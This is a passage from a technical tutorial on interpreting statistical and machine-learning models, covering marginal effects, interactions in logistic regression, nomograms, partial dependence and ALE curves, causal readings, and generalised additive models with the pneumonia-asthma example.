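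The delta method and simulation can give different intervals, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1. Arel-Bundock and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the average predicted probability among democracies runs from 0.916 to 0.995 with the delta method and from 0.859 to 0.981 with simulation. A 99 percent delta-method interval for the same quantity, with more robust standard errors, reaches 1.010. The delta method can produce this impossible probability because it puts equal margins on both sides of the estimate.

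Their package, marginaleffects, computes predictions, comparisons between predictions, and slopes. The user chooses the rows at which to compute them, whether to average, how to measure uncertainty and what hypothesis to test. The package measures uncertainty with the delta method by default, but it can also use bootstrapping (refitting the model to resampled data) or simulation. Version 0.32.0 supports more than 100 classes of statistical and machine-learning models, according to *Package {marginaleffects}*, its listing on CRAN, the main archive of R software. *Models as Prediction Machines* (Rohrer and Arel-Bundock, 2026) recommends that psychologists work this way, using the fitted model to predict outcomes under different inputs and comparing the results instead of interpreting coefficients.

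The estimate depends on which rows are averaged. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, a web tutorial, models 563,089 traffic stops in San Francisco to estimate how much more likely the police were to search a Black driver's vehicle than another driver's. Its R code gives a gap of 10.4 percentage points for men and 4.4 for women, a difference of 6.0. Its Stata code gives a difference of 5.9. The R code averages the men's gap over men and the women's over women, whereas the Stata code treats every driver first as a woman and then as a man.

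### When another feature enters the model

Marginal effects also help when a researcher compares models, because adding a feature unrelated to x usually changes the coefficient of x in logistic regression, while in linear regression it leaves the coefficient essentially unchanged.

For example, an outcome might have log-odds of −3 + 2x + 4z, where x and z are independent yes-or-no features that each equal 1 half the time. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 22 percentage points, from 5 to 27 percent when z = 0 and from 73 to 95 percent when z = 1. Without z in the model, changing x still raises the probability by 22 points, from 39 to 61 percent, but the coefficient of x falls from 2 to 0.9 even though x and z are independent.

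A logistic coefficient measures an effect relative to the variation that the model leaves unexplained. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, conclude that the sizes of odds ratios therefore can't be compared between models with different features, and that marginal effects are more robust. Gotthardt and Steglich agree for models of the same dataset, but warn that across datasets, marginal effects can and should reflect real differences in how predictable people are.

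### Interactions in probability

In 2003, the economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton pointed out that the coefficient of a product term does not measure an interaction in probability. For two yes-or-no features, that interaction is a cross-difference, also called a second difference. It is the effect of x₁ when x₂ = 1, minus its effect when x₂ = 0:

(p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀)

Here p₁₀ is the probability when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and so on. In the table below, the first model has no product term and the second has one with a coefficient of 0.2.

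| Log-odds | p₀₀ | p₁₀ and p₀₁ | p₁₁ | Effect of x₁ if x₂ = 0 | Effect of x₁ if x₂ = 1 | Cross-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + x₁ + x₂ | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.231 | +0.081 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂ | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.900 | 0.231 | 0.169 | −0.062 |

In the first model, x₂ moves the case from the flat lower end of the curve towards the steep middle, so x₁ has more effect. In the second, x₂ moves the case from the middle towards the flat upper end, where x₁ has less effect. Without its product term, the second model would have a cross-difference of −0.081. The product term's coefficient of 0.2 offsets only a small part of that, and would have to be about 1.23 to bring the cross-difference to zero.

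For two continuous features, the cross-difference becomes a derivative with respect to both. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula:

b₁₂ p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(b₂ + b₁₂x₁) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

where b₁₂ is the product coefficient. The second term comes from the bend in the curve and changes sign at p = 0.5, so the interaction can be positive for some people and negative for others. Its standard error also has to come from the whole expression, and the p-value printed beside b₁₂ does not test it.

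The data on 166 countries contain such a reversal. The product of equality and democracy has a positive coefficient of 0.038. Yet the published predictions for African countries imply that being a democracy raises the probability of impartial officials by 59 percentage points when equality is 30 out of 100, but by only 19 points when it is 90. The increase is smaller at 90 because autocracies with that much equality already have a predicted probability of 0.81. The coefficient's standard error is 0.039, so its sign is uncertain.

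Ai and Norton found 72 articles in economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models and judged that none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize checked 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* and found that 50 relied only on the coefficient on the product term to decide whether an interaction was significant.

### Which scale is the right one?

Those counts treat probability as the scale that matters. Mize states this as an assumption and defends it by pointing to the data. If 40 percent of men and 60 percent of women voted, we would naturally describe the gap as 20 percentage points, rather than as an odds ratio of 2.25 or a log-odds difference of 0.81. In 2018 the journal's editors went further, telling authors that "the case is closed" against using the product coefficient to test for interaction in such models.

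Grossmann (2025) objects in *The Problem with Interactions* that this assumes the point in dispute. As *Linear Model and Extensions* notes, e raised to the product coefficient is a correct measure of interaction on the odds-ratio scale. In the second model above, x₁ multiplies the odds by 2.7 when x₂ = 0 and by 3.3 when x₂ = 1, so its effect on the odds grows with x₂ even though its effect on the probability shrinks.

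Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates conceptual interactions, in which one feature really changes the influence of another, from mechanical ones, which arise only because the logistic curve bends. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework. If the question is who will get an A, the mechanical interaction should count, because a text can do little for a student who would get an A anyway. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are, Simonsohn would use the coefficient. That works only if the log-odds of an A rise linearly with involvement, which we cannot check from grades alone.

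The traffic-stop tutorial makes the best case against relying on the cross-difference alone. Even with no product term in the model, the cross-difference is 4.8 points, with a standard error of 0.1. It would be "significant" in any large enough sample, since two groups with different starting probabilities are on different parts of the curve. (The tutorial says it can never be zero in that situation, which is slightly too strong, since it is exactly zero when the log-odds are −1 + x₁ + x₂.) Nearly every model would give a significant result, so significance is weak evidence that race and sex interact in any interesting way.

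The log-odds scale is no more neutral than the probability scale. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, a companion tutorial, examines political donations by 46,510 professors. Professors in more Republican districts were more likely to donate to a Republican. This relation is stronger for men in a linear model but stronger for women in a logistic model, and both interaction terms are highly significant. The tutorial suggests interpreting interactions in log-odds if the logistic model describes the data best. With only two yes-or-no features, though, we cannot choose between the models by fit, because a linear and a logistic model with a product term both reproduce the four observed proportions exactly.

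Gotthardt and Steglich also note that if outcomes are less predictable in one group, the same underlying effect produces a smaller logistic coefficient there. The product term can then be nonzero even though no conceptual interaction exists. They use probabilities to show a contrast that is not visible in the coefficients. In data on friendships among pupils in Glasgow, reciprocity and shared friends reinforce each other when friendships form but partly substitute for each other when friendships continue.

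Dow and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of interaction. To show why, they give an example in which the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in one group and from 0.10 to 0.19 in the other. The second increase is larger in percentage points (9 against 5), smaller as a ratio of probabilities (1.9 against 2.0) and identical as a ratio of odds. Gelman gave similar advice to a reader whose reviewer had called Ai and Norton's method the only valid one. He replied that no single summary of a nonlinear function is complete.

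The editors' blanket rule is therefore too strong. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs differences in probability, while a researcher testing whether effects on the odds multiply can use the product coefficient. Mize and the traffic-stop tutorial at least both recommend including the product term in the model. Publishing the predicted probabilities for all four combinations would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

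### Nomograms

A nomogram is a chart for working out a model's prediction by hand. It gives each feature a ruler marked in points. The reader adds up the points and converts the total to a probability on a final ruler. The chart displays the whole model, so nobody has to choose a typical case or an average.

The two-feature example has one ruler for each feature. Let both features run from −2 to 2, and let one unit of log-odds equal 10 points. On each ruler, the value that contributes least to the log-odds gets zero points. For x₂ that value is 2, because its coefficient is negative.

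| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for x₁ | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Points for x₂ | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The lowest possible log-odds are 3 × (−2) − 2 × 2 = −10, so the log-odds equal the total points divided by 10, minus 10. The final ruler converts them to probabilities:

| Total points | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
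| Probability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets 90 + 20 = 110 points and a probability of 0.73. Raising x₂ to 2 removes 20 points and lowers the probability to 0.27. For a case with x₁ = 2, the same change lowers the total from 140 to 120 points and the probability only from 0.98 to 0.88. The feature rulers show the coefficients, and the unevenly spaced final ruler shows how the link function converts total points into a probability.

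The length of a ruler equals the size of the coefficient times the feature's range, so it does not depend on the units, but one extreme value can make a feature look important. An interaction needs extra rulers. In the model of 166 countries, the equality ruler would be almost twice as long for democracies as for autocracies. Nomograms don't show when a prediction is an extrapolation. The highest total in the example, 200 points, requires x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, which almost never occur together when the correlation is 0.8.

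### Confounding and correlated features

Converting a coefficient to probabilities does not make it causal. If a model has no products or squares, every marginal effect of a feature has the same sign as its coefficient, because p(1 − p) is always positive. If leaving old age out of a model of flu risk turns the vaccination coefficient positive, the AME of vaccination turns positive too. Arel-Bundock and colleagues say that further assumptions are needed before a comparison of predictions can show what would happen if a feature changed. The model behind the 10.4-point gap in vehicle searches adjusts for sex, age and time of day but not for the reason for the stop, so the gap does not estimate what would happen to the same driver in the same situation if only race were different.

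The conflict between −2 and +0.4 in the two-feature example also remains after converting to probabilities. Every marginal effect of x₂ is negative, but cases with x₂ = 1 have an average predicted probability of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for cases with x₂ = 0.

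## What do partial dependence and accumulated local effects plots show?

An effect display holds the other features at typical values while one feature varies. Machine learning researchers usually draw curves that average over the rows of the data instead. These curves need only the model's predictions, so the same code works for a logistic regression, a small tree or a neural network. The common versions differ in which combinations of feature values they average over, and when features are correlated, that choice can change a curve's shape or even its direction.

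### Four kinds of curve

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence (PD) in 2001. The PD of a feature xⱼ at a value v is the average prediction when xⱼ equals v in every row and the other features keep their recorded values:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Here n is the number of rows, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the values of the other features in row i. To estimate the curve, the analyst chooses a grid of values for xⱼ, sets xⱼ to the first value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each remaining value.

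Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, plot the same predictions separately for each row. The curve for row i shows f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) against v, and the PD curve is the mean of all the ICE curves.

PD and ICE curves both combine v with values from rows in which xⱼ was very different. A marginal plot avoids this by averaging only over rows where xⱼ is close to v:

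Mⱼ(v) = average of f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) over the rows with xᵢⱼ near v

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which also use nearby rows but average changes in the prediction. (A journal version with Zhu as co-author followed in 2020.) The steps are:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each. Call their edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
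2. For each row in an interval, predict once with xⱼ at the upper edge and once with xⱼ at the lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

As a formula, with nₖ rows in interval k:

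ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum over the rows in each interval. As the intervals shrink, the slope of the curve at v becomes the average slope of f among cases that really have xⱼ = v.

In the two-feature example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, a row with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3 could fall in the interval for x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. The prediction is 1.3 at the upper end of the interval and 1.7 at the lower end, so the difference is −0.4. The contribution of x₁ is 2.1 in both predictions and cancels. A marginal plot averages predictions without taking differences, so the contribution of x₁ remains in the average.

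Subtracting before averaging matters only because ALE uses nearby rows, which change as v moves. With all the rows, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values* (Cook, Gupton and colleagues, 2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, suggests that another curve, which would average slopes over all rows, might handle correlated features better than PD. Because it uses all the rows, that curve would reproduce the PD curve.

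### Linear models

For a linear model f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_q x_q, one line of algebra for each curve gives its slope:

PDⱼ(v) = bⱼv + (b₀ + the other coefficients times their features' means)

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ bⱼ(zₖ − zₖ₋₁) − constant = bⱼv − another constant, at the interval edges

Both are straight lines with slope bⱼ, however strongly the features are correlated, so they add nothing to a table of coefficients. The ICE curves are parallel lines with the same slope. Only the marginal plot is different:

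| Curve | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 3 | −2 |
| ALE | 3 | −2 |
| Marginal plot | 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 | 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 |

Apley compares a marginal plot to a regression that leaves out a relevant feature, and considers the plot of little use for finding a feature's own effect. This criticism is right for questions about the function, but not for questions about the data.

Cook and colleagues confirmed the PD result on an ordinary regression. They simulated 3,000 cases with four independent features whose true coefficients were 1, −2, 10 and 0. The regression estimated 1.0154, −2.0108, 10.0188 and 0.0013, and the slopes of the PD curves matched these estimates to within the computer's precision. A gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small trees, had average PD slopes of only 0.62, −1.55, 8.68 and −0.01 on the same data. Its curves flattened near the ends of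 each feature's range, where the true relation stays straight.

The algebra applies to the weighted sum, and a nonlinear link changes the result. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 3x₁ − 2x₂ is the log-odds of an outcome and the features are jointly normal. When x₂ goes from 0 to 1, the PD curve for the probability falls by 22 percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.28. The ALE curve falls by 32 points, and the marginal plot rises by 6. PD and ALE disagree even though the model has no product term. PD includes many unusual cases in which x₁ is far from x₂, and their log-odds are so extreme that a change in x₂ hardly moves the probability. ALE uses only cases like those in the data, and these cases tend to lie on the steeper part of the logistic curve. A report that shows a PD or ALE curve for a logistic regression should therefore state whether the vertical axis is log-odds or probability.

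### A product of two features

The curves also differ when the model contains an interaction. An example is f = x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is again 0.8. The table gives each curve at five values of x₁.

| x₁ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICE, row with x₂ = 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ICE, row with x₂ = −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
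| ALE | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Marginal plot | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The PD at v is v times the mean of x₂, which is zero, so the curve is flat. PD gives every row the same x₁, and the rows with positive and negative x₂ cancel. Each ICE curve is a straight line through the origin whose slope is that row's x₂, so the curves fan out on both sides of zero. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) warn in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that a flat PD curve can mean either that a feature has no influence or that opposite trends cancel. The ICE curves distinguish the two cases.

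For ALE, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and cases with x₁ = v have an average x₂ of 0.8v. Adding up 0.8v gives 0.4v², and centring gives the parabola 0.4(x₁² − 1). When x₁ is positive, x₂ usually is too, so a small increase in x₁ raises the prediction for most real cases. When x₁ is negative, x₂ is usually negative and the same increase lowers it. (Apley prints the curve as ρ(x₁² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. That is twice what the paper's definition gives, and matches the marginal plot after centring.)

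So PD correctly shows an average over all pairings of x₁ with x₂, and ALE correctly adds up the average local slopes among pairings that occur. Apley suggests that the parabola may be more revealing but calls the debate largely academic, because nobody should interpret a main effect alone when there is a strong interaction.

Unlike the flat line, the parabola could suggest that individual rows have a U-shaped response. No row has one, since every ICE curve is straight. ALE builds the left side of its curve from one group of rows and the right side from another. Someone who applied the parabola to a single case with x₂ = 1 would expect the same prediction at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, but the prediction rises from −1 to 1. The interaction produces the entire ALE curve in this example, which contradicts the claim in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques based on accumulated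 local effects (ALE)* (Okoli, 2024) that interactions do not affect ALE values.

Both methods can also show two features together. For the model x₁x₂, the two-feature PD is x₁x₂ itself. The two-feature ALE plot is easy to misread because it removes the main effects and shows only the interaction. Apley fitted boosted trees to census data on 30,162 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. In the ALE interaction plot for 75-year-olds, the curve falls by 0.5 log-odds as weekly hours go from 35 to 80. Adding back the main effect of hours turns this into a rise of about 0.6.

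### Splitting the data

ICE plots become hard to read with thousands of rows. Regional methods divide the data into groups whose curves are more alike and draw an average curve for each group. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) name two such methods, REPID and GADGET, in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*.

In the product example, splitting the rows by the sign of x₂ replaces the flat PD curve for x₁ with two lines of opposite slope. The average of x₂ is about 0.8 among rows with positive x₂, so the PD curve in that group has slope 0.8, and the curve in the other group has slope −0.8. The split removes about 64 percent of the variance in the slopes of the ICE curves, but within each group the slopes still range from near zero to 2 or more in size. When a regression formula contains the product x₁x₂, the analyst already knows to split on x₂, and a predictor effect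 display gives much the same picture. A search for regions is more useful for a tree ensemble, which has no list of terms showing which features interact.

### Extrapolation

Extrapolation means taking a model's predictions at feature combinations absent from the data. Partial dependence does this whenever features are strongly correlated. In the two-feature example, setting x₂ to 2 in every row leaves about half the rows with x₁ below zero. Among real cases with x₂ = 2, x₁ averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is below zero only about 4 times in 1,000.

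Cook and colleagues give an example using house prices. To estimate the effect of floor area around 5,000 square feet, partial dependence (PD) takes a one-bedroom house of 500 square feet and enlarges it to 5,000 while keeping the single bedroom. They point out that the usual reading of a regression coefficient relies on the same improbable house, an assumption that PD makes visible.

Apley shows the consequences in a simulation with 200 cases. The values of x₁ and x₂ lie along the line x₂ = x₁, with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each, and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂². Apley fitted a regression tree with about 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁, while the ALE curves for both features were close to the true line and parabola. The marginal plots for the two features looked nearly the same because each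 combined the effects of both.

A tree fails here because each leaf covers a rectangle and predicts the average outcome of the training cases inside it, even in parts of the rectangle that have no data. Suppose a leaf contains the cases with x₂ near 0.9 and extends across all values of x₁. Its training cases also have x₁ near 0.9, so it predicts about 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 throughout the leaf. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, where there are no data, the correct value is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The PD curve at x₁ = 0.2 averages predictions at many such points.

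A regression of the form b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂² would do better, because it recovers the true coefficients from the same noiseless data and gives 1.01 at the empty point. Apley says that extrapolation might be reliable for a simple parametric model of the correct form. But that form is hard to find from the data, because x₁ + x₂², x₂ + x₂² and x₁ + x₁² all give the same outcome on the line x₂ = x₁. At the empty point, they give 1.01, 1.71 and 0.24. Only the small scatter around the line can distinguish them, and in noisy data that may not be enough.

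High accuracy doesn't rule out the problem either. Apley repeated the exercise 50 times with noisy outcomes and a small neural network. The network's cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed, but its PD curves were badly wrong in many repetitions. Its ALE curves were close to the truth every time. Cross-validation tests a model on cases that resemble the training data, so it cannot detect errors where there is no data.

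Extrapolation does not always matter in practice. In the census example, Apley found the PD and ALE plots nearly identical. ALE's clearer advantage there was speed, because it needs two predictions per row for a main effect, while PD needs one for each grid point. On a laptop, each ALE main-effect plot took about 9 seconds and each PD plot about 9 minutes.

Extrapolation also lets someone mislead an auditor. Xin and colleagues show that a modeller can make PD plots hide discrimination by changing predictions mainly where there are no data, which leaves nearly all predictions for real people the same. This is harder with a linear regression whose formula is public, since an auditor can read every term.

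### Sources of error

A curve computed from a finite sample is an estimate, even without extrapolation. Heiß and colleagues compare the estimated PD or ALE curve with the one that the true function would give, and divide the expected squared error as follows:

error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

| Component | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| Model bias | Models fitted to different samples are wrong in the same direction on average |
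| Estimation bias | The averaging step is off on average, for example because ALE uses intervals of finite width |
| Model variance | Another training sample would give a different model |
| Estimation variance | Another sample of rows would give a different curve for the same model |

The estimation variance of PD at each point equals the variance of the ICE curves there divided by n. After centring, it is zero for a feature without interactions, because all the ICE curves then have the same shape. The estimation variance of ALE also depends on interactions, but it shrinks with the number of rows in each interval instead of the total number of rows. In a linear model without product terms, the only uncertainty in the slope of either curve therefore comes from the coefficient.

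Okoli notes that several ALE packages compute confidence intervals by resampling the data but keeping the same fitted model, which the paper calls data-only bootstrapping. For a linear regression, every resample would give the same slope, so the interval would have zero width, as if the slope were known exactly. Okoli recommends refitting the model on each resample when the dataset is small. Cook and colleagues refitted their regression this way and obtained standard errors of 0.012 for the PD slopes, compared with 0.013 from the usual regression formula.

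Heiß and colleagues tested their analysis on three artificial datasets with known true functions. One had correlated features, one came from a standard test function with several kinds of curve, and one came from a physics formula for the interference of waves. They fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, with one version of each tuned well and another designed to overfit. They used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases and repeated everything 30 times. They computed the curves from the training data, from a held-out fifth of the data, or by five-fold cross-validation, which fits five models and averages the curves computed on each model's held-out part.

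Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these curves on training data, where an overfitted model might make them misleading. The table shows the mean squared error for x₁ in the dataset with correlated features, for the tuned models and 1,250 cases.

| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, additive model with interactions | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
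| PD, XGBoost | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, additive model with interactions | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| ALE, XGBoost | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Training data gave the smallest error in every row of the table. Heiß and colleagues found that any bias from reusing the training data was negligible, even for the overfitted models, and that sample size mattered more. The small held-out sample reduced ALE's accuracy the most. With 250 observations and about 100 intervals, each interval has only two or three observations on average, and some may have none.

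They also recommend cross-validation, particularly for models that overfit, because averaging five models reduces the model variance. For the PD of x₂ in the overfitted XGBoost model, cross-validation cut the total variance from 0.226 to 0.129. The case for cross-validation is weaker for ALE in small samples. In the table, its estimates have about twice the error of those from training data for XGBoost, and nearly five times the error for the additive model.

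Error differs much more between the models than between the strategies. For PD on training data, XGBoost has 55 times the error of the additive model, and nearly all of XGBoost's error is bias. With 10,000 cases, its bias was still 0.41, compared with 0.02 for the additive model. The most likely explanation is extrapolation. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, and the additive model can represent the true function, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, while a sum of trees can only approximate it where there are data. The results support Apley's argument that a model of the right form can stay accurate when it extrapolates. The tests covered only a few features and two types of model, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

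### Causal readings

None of these curves uses the outcome, so by themselves they describe only the model. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that PD nevertheless has the same formula as a standard method for estimating causal effects, Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment:

average outcome if we set x to v = average over C of E[Y | x = v, C]

Here Y is the outcome, C is a set of other variables, and E[Y | x = v, C] is the average outcome among cases with those values. If a model estimates that average accurately and C consists of its other features, the right-hand side is the PD curve.

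The formula gives the causal effect only if C includes nothing that x affects and blocks every path that could create a non-causal association between x and the outcome, such as a path through a common cause. Zhao and Hastie therefore require a model that predicts well, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject, and a suitable plot. The diagram is usually the hard part, because the data alone rarely determine it.

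Zhao and Hastie use the example of air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution does not affect any of the other features, which include crime, rooms per house and distance to the centre, and that these features account for all common causes of pollution and prices. Under these assumptions, PD curves from three machine-learning models suggest that nitrogen oxides have little effect on prices until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a factor missing from the data.

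The wage regression in the first section fails the first condition. At a given age, another year of schooling means one year less of work experience, so education affects another feature in the model. The PD curve for education holds experience fixed and shows a gain of 13 percent per year of schooling. If age is fixed instead, another year of schooling lowers experience by a year, and the predicted logarithm of the wage rises by 0.055 − 0.035 = 0.020, a gain of under 5 percent. Deleting age and adjusting the other coefficients as before changes the PD slope for education but not this second figure.

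In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) provide curves for such cases. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, changes one feature, lets the features that depend on it change too, and then computes the predictions. The resulting curve shows what they call total dependence. A second curve, which they prove is identical to PD, keeps the other features at their observed values and shows direct dependence.

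In their example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

When income (P) rises from 0.5 to 1, its direct effect lowers salary by 0.75, but funding rises by 1.75, so salary rises by 1.00 in total. A linear model fitted to these data has a straight partial dependence line for income, while its total dependence is curved because funding is a curved function of income. A random forest, which averages many trees, has a rising partial dependence curve for income even though the true direct effect is negative. The causal model of the features cannot correct a predictive model that has learned the wrong function.

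In lecture slides, Loftus connects total dependence with indirect discrimination. A lender's model might give little direct weight to a protected characteristic but depend on it heavily through income or occupation. A PD plot would not show that indirect dependence.

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. PD can show how a model's output responds when someone overwrites an input without any assumption about common causes, because the output depends only on the inputs. Using PD to explain real outcomes requires the back-door conditions. Zhao also interprets ALE causally, as a direct effect, but this requires an assumption about how the features affect one another, even when the only aim is to explain the model. Zhao and Loftus and colleagues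 use "natural direct effect" differently. For a binary feature, Zhao averages over the cases where the feature is 0, which gives ALE, while Loftus and colleagues average over all cases, which gives PD. The two averages are equal for a linear model without interactions.

In the two-feature example, the total effect of x₂ on the prediction depends heavily on the causal model. If x₂ affects x₁, so that raising x₂ by one unit raises x₁ by 0.8, the total effect is +0.4, the slope of the marginal plot. If x₁ affects x₂, or a third variable affects both, changing x₂ does not change x₁, and the effect is −2. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of effects under several plausible causal models. For x₂ the range would be −2 to +0.4, and if the features are jointly normal, no amount of data on those two features alone could narrow it.

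## Can the curves of an additive model be read at face value?

Analysts compute PD and ALE curves from a finished model. A generalised additive model (GAM) consists of curves to begin with. It has a function of each feature where a linear or logistic regression has a coefficient times the feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_q(x_q)

Here g is the link function, E[y] is the predicted mean, and each f is a shape function, which may bend or jump. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that GAMs include linear models, which include point scores like Rudin's five-item score for arrest risk. In the two-feature example, the shape functions are the straight lines 3x₁ and −2x₂. A shape function therefore has the same meaning as a coefficient, with the other features held fixed.

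Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction. Software therefore shifts each curve to average zero over the training data and puts the constants into β₀. To make a prediction, a reader looks up the height of each curve, adds the heights to β₀ and undoes the link. The full set of curves is the model itself, whereas a PD plot of a neural network is only a summary of one. (If a GAM has no interactions, its PD and ALE curves on the scale of the weighted sum have the same shapes as its own curves.)

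### Splines and boosted trees

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s, using smoothing splines, which are flexible curves with a penalty for bending. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the original fitting method, backfitting, which takes the features in turn and refits each curve to whatever the other curves leave unexplained.

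Many newer GAMs use small decision trees. The best known is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of a free Python package that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out the training steps for a yes-or-no outcome:

1. Give every case the same starting score, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data.
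2. Fit a shallow tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the score.
3. Do the same for each of the other features.
4. Repeat the cycle, often thousands of times, until the error on held-out data stops falling.
5. Add up each feature's trees, which gives a single curve made of steps.
6. Find the pairs of features that best predict the remaining errors, and fit a two-way table for each pair in the same manner.
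7. Centre all the terms.

The software draws the two-way tables as heat maps. In Hsiao and colleagues' made-up example, a case gets −0.36 from one feature, +0.13 from another and +0.25 from the pair. With an intercept of zero, the score is +0.02 and the probability 50.5 percent. (The paper prints −0.02 and 49.5 percent, which puts the case in the wrong class.)

EBMs predict well for models of this kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at classification. It is less certain that EBMs are easy to read. Mumuni and Mumuni consider GAMs highly interpretable when they have a few smooth curves, but EBMs often have many curves that aren't smooth.

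### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a separate system that learned if-then rules found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Sending them home because a model predicted a low risk would have endangered them. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and worried about others they could not see. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned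 that asthma lowers risk, but in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise terms on one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The GAM's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients who had it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

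The graph could not show why asthmatic patients died less often. It would have looked the same if asthma had a biological benefit, and the explanation came from knowing how hospitals treated these patients. The model also predicts lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care explains these results too, but say this needs investigation. Redrawing the asthma graph would also require knowing how many of the asthmatic patients would have died without intensive care, which cannot be determined from the data.

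Since asthma is a yes-or-no feature, its graph contains no more information than a coefficient, and logistic regression had already revealed the problem. Curves are more useful for features such as heart rate. The model assigns high risk to very slow and very fast heart rates and nearly the same risk to all rates between 40 and 120. But the data contain no recorded rates in that range. The hospitals apparently treated such rates as normal and entered 0, as they did for 91 percent of patients. A reader who saw only the curve would mistake its flat middle for a pattern in recorded heart rates.

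### Concurvity

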